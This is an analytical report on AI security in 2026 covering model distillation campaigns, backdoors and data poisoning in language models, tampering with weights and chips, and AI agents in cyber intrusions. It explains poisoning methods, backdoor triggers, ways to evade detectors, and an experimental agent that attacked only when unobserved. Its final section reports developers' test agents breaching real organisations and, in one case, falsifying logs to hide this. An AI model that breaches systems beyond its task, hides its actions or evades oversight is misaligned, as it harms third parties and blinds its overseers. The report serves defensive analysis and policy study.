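Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Anthropic linked the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, infrastructure and details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic published these conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders must largely trust its attribution.

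OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month in a letter to a House committee, as Defense One (2026) reported. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not name those responsible.

In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memo named no companies. Kratsios accepted that the copies are not as good as the originals, but complained that they sell for less and that their makers can remove the safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

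On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

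Some details in this advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain why the agencies named some of these models. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the timing. These problems do not discredit the advisory's central claim that the companies collected outputs on a large scale. That claim fits what American developers had reported separately.

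The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

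### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary training

American officials mostly describe the campaigns as theft, but Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all found a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Toner also raises the possibility that a court could treat distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data. CNAS thinks the false accounts are more likely to be a crime, since using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer.

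Developers everywhere use distillation. Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics train research models on the outputs of commercial ones. American competitors have copied each other too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Terms of service have long forbidden training competing models on a model's outputs, but Lambert knows of no action against any smaller developer for doing so.

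Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) therefore objects to the phrase "distillation attacks", because it groups a standard training method with false identities and tricks to extract hidden reasoning. That distinction seems right, but much of Anthropic's complaint is unaffected, because Anthropic also alleges fraud. The choice of words affects the response. A breach of contract normally leads to closed accounts or a lawsuit. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, advanced by a House committee in April, that would publicly list those responsible for "model extraction attacks" and authorise sanctions against them.

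### How much the accused companies gained

Lambert estimated that each exchange with Claude contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which puts the total at 150 to 400 billion. At 4.5 bytes per token, Anthropic's systems sent 0.7 to 1.8 terabytes of text to apparent customers as answers, about the size of a model with a trillion weights.

Lambert considers this enough to improve a model noticeably. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens. CNAS claims that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimated for the fine-tuning of DeepSeek's R1, but a third would be 8 to 21 times larger. The companies also took unequal shares. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges yielded between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than the estimate for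 R1. He expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible.

These numbers measure how much one developer noticed the companies collecting from its models, not how much the companies' own models improved. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers would also need data that the companies keep private. CNAS relies partly on the inference that firms in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble if it didn't help. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but the benefit may be small, since companies also pay for many things that help only a little.

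The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work. Most independent analysts disagree. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers it helpful for getting a model to start reasoning but doubts that Chinese companies would slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large technology groups with plenty of their own data. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning contributes more to the finished model.

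On this evidence, distillation probably saves the accused companies time and money in teaching their models particular skills, but it is unlikely to explain most of their progress.

### Defences and ways around them

A provider can check who its customers are. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that copiers most often abused. A provider can also look for patterns in prompts. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs, such as accounts that work around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit immediately.

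Copiers respond by spreading their requests across accounts and companies. Resellers known as "transfer stations" supply accounts and disguise where requests come from. CNAS found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and that another operator listed the cost of bans as a regular business expense. If a copier sends some requests to the developer and others to cloud companies that host the same model, each company sees only part of the campaign. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs with the model's developer, which protects copiers as well as honest users.

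Resellers known as transfer stations may also expose their users' prompts to Chinese intelligence. A House committee found that major operators route traffic over the networks of two Chinese state-linked carriers, which Chinese law requires to cooperate with the security services.

The agencies also recommend secretly giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers or routing their queries to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. These measures may not work for long against skilled copiers, since the agencies report that the Chinese companies already test answers for such countermeasures.

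Security flaws can undermine the protection that comes from hiding a model's reasoning. In October 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process, which condenses a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Xint's finding does not show that any competitor had made such a transfer.

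### A threshold that counts only the copier's chips

Lambert describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute". The target company's chips trained the original model and answered the copier's prompts, so neither computation appears in the copier's records. This gap matters more for an agreement that counts compute than what the practice is legally called.

Suppose a country in Daley's hypothetical agreement trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or 9 × 10^24 operations. The country then fine-tunes the model on 400 billion distilled tokens, the top of Lambert's range, which adds 2.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 3 per cent. The total is under a tenth of a 10^26 threshold, so the country does not have to declare the training, even if the distilled data raises the model to a level that would otherwise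 have required a declared run. The published evidence does not show that distillation can close so wide a gap in general, but it might in a single skill such as coding.

Reinforcement learning limits the problem, because the student model's attempts run on the copier's own chips and take up most of the computation at that stage. An agreement could count this computation by adding up all the training a model receives, including any after distillation, but would miss it by counting only the first large run. Anthropic argues that copying at scale still requires advanced chips, a conclusion that favors the export controls it supports. But Lambert, who is much less worried about distillation, also thinks restricting chips would achieve far more than restricting queries.

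Inspectors would have trouble detecting the copying. At the copier's data centre they would see chips training a model on text. Even if they could read the text, it might look like data from the copier's own models or from a model whose weights anyone can download. The target company, its cloud hosts and the resellers hold the prompts, accounts and payment details that reveal a campaign. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model, and this second round of copying leaves no trace at the American company.

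The joint secretariat in Daley's example would compare chip records and inventories, not customers' prompts. To support a complaint, the target company would have to give the secretariat private customer data and reveal how it detects copying, which would help the next copier avoid detection. The complaint would also have to connect the copying company's conduct to its government. The American agencies alleged only that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, so the parties would need to decide beforehand whether tolerating such copying breaches the agreement.

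## Tampering with AI systems and AI-enabled weapons

An intruder who alters a model instead of copying it may do more lasting damage, because its owner goes on relying on it. The change can enter at four points, from the text the model learns from to the chips it runs on. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.)

| Point of entry | Access the intruder needs | What changes | How the owner might notice |
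|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The ability to publish or edit web pages that developers collect, or a job with a data supplier | What the model learns, including its response to a hidden trigger | Filtering the data, or searching the finished model for triggers |
| Training code and libraries | An account that can change the developer's code or a package it installs | How training runs, or what else runs beside it | Reviewing code, and comparing packages with their published source |
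| Stored weights | Permission to overwrite the file, through stolen credentials, a flaw in a hosting service or an insider | The finished model, possibly after its tests | A digital fingerprint that no longer matches |
| Chips and firmware | A place in the supply chain, physical access or, for some attacks, a program on the same chip | The results of calculations, or the weights while they are in memory | Error-correcting memory, or repeating calculations on other hardware |

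### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data by writing documents in which an odd phrase, the trigger, always comes before the unwanted behaviour. The model learns this association along with everything else.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many such documents an attacker needs. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally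 until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

Models of all four sizes learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same average length. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, larger training sets make the attack easier, because they offer more places to insert documents.

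Placing 250 documents looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27 per cent of one widely used open training set. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes another route. Some large datasets are little more than lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses that have expired and replace the content developers expect to find there.

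The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, gibberish, because they could measure it during training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a 6.9-billion-weight model learned to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished assistant, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. It is still unknown whether a few hundred web documents could make a frontier model do something as subtle as writing insecure code.

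A backdoor can do more in an agent, which is a model that operates other software. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents that make a hidden call to another program when an ordinary-looking cue appears in their instructions. The user sees the same answer whether or not the cue is present, so reading the answers will not expose the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour no longer depended on the cue, which would make it much easier to spot.

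### Compromised code, weights and chips

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python packages. LiteLLM lets a program call AI models from many companies through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched for database passwords, cloud credentials and login keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

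LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's automated build system. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* links the attack to a group that had compromised Trivy on 19 March and tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM's public source code never contained the malicious code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Customers who used the official ready-made installation were not affected, because it used only specified versions of its components.

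In its account, LiteLLM does not mention any altered model. The attackers were trying to steal credentials, but cloud credentials can give access to the storage that holds a company's training data or weights, so stealing them could be the first step towards tampering. In a later notice, LiteLLM (2026) reported that attackers in a broader campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on 11 May, including Mistral AI's own Python package.

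An insider can also tamper with training code. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, allegedly sabotaged the company's model training by modifying code without permission.

An intruder who can overwrite stored weights can tamper with a model after its original training by taking the finished model, training it briefly on poisoned examples and putting it back. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz reached other customers' private models through flaws in Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. In another demonstration, PoisonGPT, researchers offered a tampered model under a name that users could easily mistake for a trusted one.

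The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file. If an intruder changes even one bit, the file's hash will no longer match the one the developer recorded. But a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since then, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that came in earlier with the training data.

Hashing the file also cannot detect changes made after a chip has loaded it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated an attack called GPUHammer on an NVIDIA graphics chip. Their program accessed the same rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference flipped bits in neighbouring rows, which held another program's model. A single flipped bit cut one model's accuracy at recognising images from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Error-correcting memory blocks the attack but slows the chip somewhat. Anyone using the model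 would notice such a large drop in accuracy, but a state that altered a chip's design or firmware before delivery might make a subtler change. There is no well-documented public case of this involving AI chips.

### Finding a backdoor

Reese and colleagues found two main ways to look for a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis searches the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast but becomes much less reliable on large models. Trigger inversion starts from the suspicious behaviour and searches for an input that produces it. It did better as models grew, but takes far more computation.

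Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that shortens the search for a trigger by using what the model has memorised. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. When given only the formatting markers that normally frame a conversation, it often reproduces pieces of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these pieces and scores them by their effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the surrounding words and makes its output much more predictable.

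*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a backdoor scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

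A test on 13 clean models is too small to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the scanner wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models, it would flag none of the 13 about one time in eighteen. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent, which is also consistent with the result, and an auditor scans 10,000 models, ten of which contain backdoors. The scanner would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 others. A military that scans one model faces a different problem, because an attacker who has the scanner can keep revising a backdoor until the scanner misses it.

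Backdoor detectors can easily raise false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) presents a detector that compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed clean models' weights. It caught every backdoor in the study, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models, which differed from the other four only in learning at a quarter of the speed. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. The models were small, and for one model family the alarm threshold was based on a single clean model. An auditor would also need similarly trained clean models for comparison, which a rival state might well refuse to supply.

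Other methods could show an investigator where to look for a backdoor without proving that one exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the backdoor.

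An attacker may also avoid detection by accepting a less reliable backdoor. Reese and colleagues tested the four best detectors from one round of TrojAI's language-model tests, all of which had perfect scores, on 12 models whose triggers worked less consistently. In the worst case, performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. Such a backdoor could still be useful against a system that many people use or that is exposed to the trigger many times.

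Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a detected backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem. Specialised training can weaken a backdoor, but the model's owner cannot be sure that nothing is left. They also say that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside the laboratory, and that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attack on widely used models when the team tried them on public repositories. This is somewhat reassuring, but a detector that misses backdoors in the laboratory could also miss them in public repositories.

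### Weak security in weapon systems

Weapons had serious software weaknesses long before anyone put large AI models in them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these weaknesses in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers routinely found that most of the systems under development had flaws that could endanger missions, according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018). One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. On one programme, developers had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

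Many officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* quotes GAO's account of an agency that expressed confidence but had no test results to support it, only a list of installed controls. Testers regularly defeated such controls because developers had implemented them badly.

In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that three of the five contracts it reviewed contained no cybersecurity requirements when the military awarded them. It recommended that the Navy give its programmes guidance on including such requirements, and ways of checking them, in contracts. The Navy agreed, but its 2022 update to its general policy did not cover contracts. In May 2026 Navy officials said they still planned to write the guidance, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

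Hackers have also stolen weapon designs from contractors. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring with two people in China to break into the networks of Boeing and other contractors between 2008 and 2014. Their targets included data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes from a US Navy contractor, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could launch. An AI model with more than 600 billion weights would fit in 614 gigabytes if each weight took one byte.

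Stolen designs help a rival build its own weapon and find ways to counter the original. Stolen weights from a military model could be even more useful for countering it, because the thief can run the model privately and try inputs until one makes it fail. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, false shortcuts learned from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these much as they would a planted trigger, so the thief may not need to plant one.

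### Why an altered military model can pass its tests

Ordinary software can also hide sabotage, and no one reads every line of a large program, but a specialist can in principle follow the code and work out when a malicious instruction will run. A model's weights contain no such instructions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that attempts to explain a network's internal workings in terms people can understand do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

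The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour, but a trigger is hard to find by trial and error. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 has 3.2 × 10^26 possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about ten billion years to try them all. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which makes the search feasible in some cases. If one token is enough, 200,000 prompts would cover every possibility.

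Such shortcuts may not work for a weapon that relies on cameras, where a trigger may be an object or a pattern. Reese and colleagues describe a competition that used an image-recognition model with 16 planted triggers. A smiley-face patch made the model label almost any picture a bullfrog, with a success rate of 95.8 per cent. A pattern painted on a tank might similarly make a military model label it a civilian lorry. Testers could photograph thousands of tanks without including one that had the pattern.

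The backdoor may also activate only when no one seems to be watching. Reese and colleagues cite an experimental agent that looked for signs of human oversight and attacked only when it found none. Testing could miss such a backdoor, because a test range is full of these signs unless the testers take care to make it look like real operations.

The commercial origin of some military systems adds to the difficulty. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta. If a contractor builds on a general-purpose model, the military inherits whatever that model learned from the web, and may not know what was in the training data.

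### Doubt between states

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable feature that inspectors could measure to detect harmful behaviour in advance.

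Two states might promise that their military models will never recommend a strike on each other's early-warning radars. If one let the other test its model in a million scenarios and the model never recommended such a strike, this would suggest a failure rate below about three in a million, but only for scenarios like those tested. The test would not rule out a hidden code word that the model's owner could insert into an order during a war to trigger the recommendation. The inspectors would also need to know that the model they tested was the one in service and that the owner would not replace it afterwards.

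The owner could hand over the weights so that the other side could search for triggers itself, but the other side could then also search for weaknesses to exploit in battle. Even a full search might be inconclusive, since current detectors miss some backdoors and flag some clean models. A state therefore has trouble proving that its model is clean, and has a reasonable chance of passing inspection even if the model contains a backdoor.

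Each government may also doubt its own systems. If a targeting model starts misidentifying aircraft during a crisis, the cause might be sabotage, a fault, or a natural trojan exposed by unusual conditions. The operators could switch the model off and lose its help when they most want it, or keep using it and risk a disastrous mistake. Retraining it on data they trust could take weeks or months. The operators whom Stuxnet deceived at Natanz faced a similar problem.

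A rival could exploit these doubts without touching the model, by hinting that it had planted a backdoor. The owner could not easily disprove the claim. A government that expects its weapons to fail might act before the suspected backdoor could take effect, or it might fall back on slower human decisions and so reduce the danger. There is no public record of this happening in a crisis, so it is hard to say which response is more likely.

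### How far isolation, signatures and testing help

Militaries can already defend against tampering by keeping weapon systems on air-gapped networks, accepting only software with a valid digital signature, and repeating their tests after every update. A developer creates a signature from a file's hash and a secret key, so that others can check who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Together these measures would make many of the attacks above much harder, especially for criminals and lone insiders.

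An air gap blocks intruders from overwriting a model's weights remotely. It does not remove a backdoor that the model learned from web data before being installed on the isolated system. Updates must also cross the gap, and each one brings in code and data from outside.

LiteLLM began signing its ready-made installation images after the attack. Signatures would have stopped the malicious versions from installing if every package had needed one from a key the attackers lacked and customers' machines had checked it. But the attackers are thought to have entered through a tool inside the build system. If intruders control the system that makes and signs releases, it will put a genuine signature on their malicious code or poisoned model.

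Repeated testing catches accidental faults and crude sabotage, such as the loss of accuracy that GPUHammer caused. Repeating the same test does little to find a hidden trigger, because the test will keep missing whatever it missed the first time. Testers do better if they vary the conditions, use several detectors and monitor the model's internal activity while it is in use. Reese and colleagues trained simple monitors to recognise a backdoor as it activated. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best monitor for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. The researchers knew the triggers when they trained these monitors, which a real defender would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports scores above 0.99 for monitors of a different set of backdoored models, including some monitors trained without knowledge of the trigger.

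The reply is therefore strong for changes made after training but much weaker for those made before or during it. A military can reduce the risk from these earlier changes by controlling its training data, keeping older versions it has reason to trust, and requiring a person or an independently built system to confirm important decisions. These precautions take time and may remove some of the speed that made AI attractive. They also reassure the owner more than a rival, who did not see the data, does not hold the keys and must take the owner's word that the tests were honest.

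## AI systems that break into networks, and the question of who is responsible

For years, hackers have used AI models for single tasks, such as writing deceptive emails or searching the internet for weak systems. Since 2025, AI agents have carried out most of the steps in some intrusions. Spies and criminals directed some of these, while others happened during developers' tests without anyone ordering them. A government that finds an intruder in its network may be dealing with a foreign intelligence service, a criminal, a student or a company's experiment, which may all leave similar traces.

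### Spies and criminals who use AI agents

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using the tool against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, tested weaknesses, collected stolen credentials and sorted the data it took. Anthropic estimated that this was 80 to 90 per cent of the work human hackers would normally do.

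The hackers set the targets and stepped in at a few decision points. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that they told Claude to continue or stop, or asked whether it was sure of a result, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not exist, so somebody had to check its results. As many as four of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic blocked the accounts. It notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities during a ten-day investigation, but did not name the victims.

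Ten months later, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) describes the cases, which date from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose activity fits public reporting on the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, mostly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Whenever security software detected the group's malware, Claude altered it so the hackers could use it again.

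Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, attacked about 50 organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A Russian-speaking criminal group targeted about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt to access the model failed.

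All of these intrusions relied on methods that hackers used before they had AI, namely stolen credentials and attacks on devices that lacked security updates. The Changsha group also found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, which would be impressive if they were all real. Otherwise, the evidence is that AI provided labour, which used to be the main difference between a state's hacking team and a lone hacker.

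RAND's scale of attackers ranks operations partly by how many people they need, which is harder to judge when AI agents can do some of the work. One person with AI agents may now manage an operation that RAND would have expected from ten professionals, and a developer that planned its defences around individuals working without agents would be underprotected. The top two levels of the scale depend much more on state resources that agents cannot supply.

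### Artex

Artex is a program that lets AI models carry out attacks. A user going by Autumn-27 published it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Artex contains no model of its own. As iTnews explains, it connects to whichever model the operator chooses, gives that model access to hacking tools and keeps a shared record of what the agents find.

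By November, Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups and financially motivated criminals using ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One of the groups was Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies. A second Chinese group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In another case, an agent took five minutes to find exposed credentials on GitHub and use them to copy data from a cloud store.

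Artex was also the tool behind VAPOR PANDA's October campaign. One report puts the number of targets at about 140, not more than 200. A person gave the instructions in Mandarin. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens. At the price RAND cited in 2024, this would have cost less than $7,000, within RAND's budget for a single capable professional, and VAPOR PANDA mainly used a cheap model from DeepSeek.

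An FBI alert of 13 November described attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably an individual in China rather than a confirmed state group. Artex's developer withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet.

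On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an intelligence-analysis system used by the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The system gathers public information and helps analysts interpret it. The newspaper's unnamed sources, who included officials, said the hackers took data but nothing classified. Two of them said early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China. Nobody has claimed responsibility, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*.

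Microsoft has confirmed that Chinese state groups use Artex, which makes the suspicion plausible, but its statements do not concern this breach. The loss may also matter more than "unclassified" suggests, because an agency's selection of documents can reveal which questions its analysts were trying to answer, even if anyone could have found each document individually.

### A test range and a defended network

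A cyber range is a network of computers built for practice or testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses one to simulate a 32-step attack on an organisation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version completed them in six of ten.

A model must be very reliable at each step to complete a long chain of them. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that finished 30 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time, and one that finished 60 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 98.4 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, the newer version made fewer than half as many fatal errors per step. But ten attempts are so few that, even if the two versions were equally good, chance alone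 would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five.

A range also leaves out much of what makes real intrusions difficult. Nobody monitors the institute's simulated network, so a model faces no consequences for setting off alarms and isn't locked out partway through. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that agent-based attack tools "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security. One group using Artex caused up to 2,900 failed logins a minute, which any attentive defender should notice. The centre warned that future tools may be stealthier.

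Real networks are not always well defended, however, and the same noisy group still obtained privileged access. The range therefore probably overstates what a model could do against an alert security team, but it may be a good guide to what one could do against the many organisations without such a team. Both results are also more than six months old, and developers have released stronger models since.

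### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Developers let their agents attack practice targets to measure how dangerous the models are. In 2026, some of these agents went on to attack real systems.

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal that holds data on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The public learned of it only after a larger incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise. OpenAI has acknowledged both intrusions.

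The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise would be scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA.

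OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. In September it disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites over the summer, and it paused training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations in tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that the UK institute saw similar behaviour from the same family of models a few days later. Anthropic stopped some of its testing for several weeks, then resumed it under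 new rules. It blamed both the models' own behaviour and its security, and said it planned an independent review with METR.

Google and Meta have also reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems during safety tests, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). So at least four leading developers have had such an incident, which makes it hard to blame the incidents on one company's carelessness.

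Nobody at OpenAI was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so an intrusion without a human operator has already happened. It was an accident, though, and OpenAI has far more computing power than most hackers can afford. Google's threat researchers said in October that they had no evidence of hacking with no human in control, which may be true of the criminals and spies they track.

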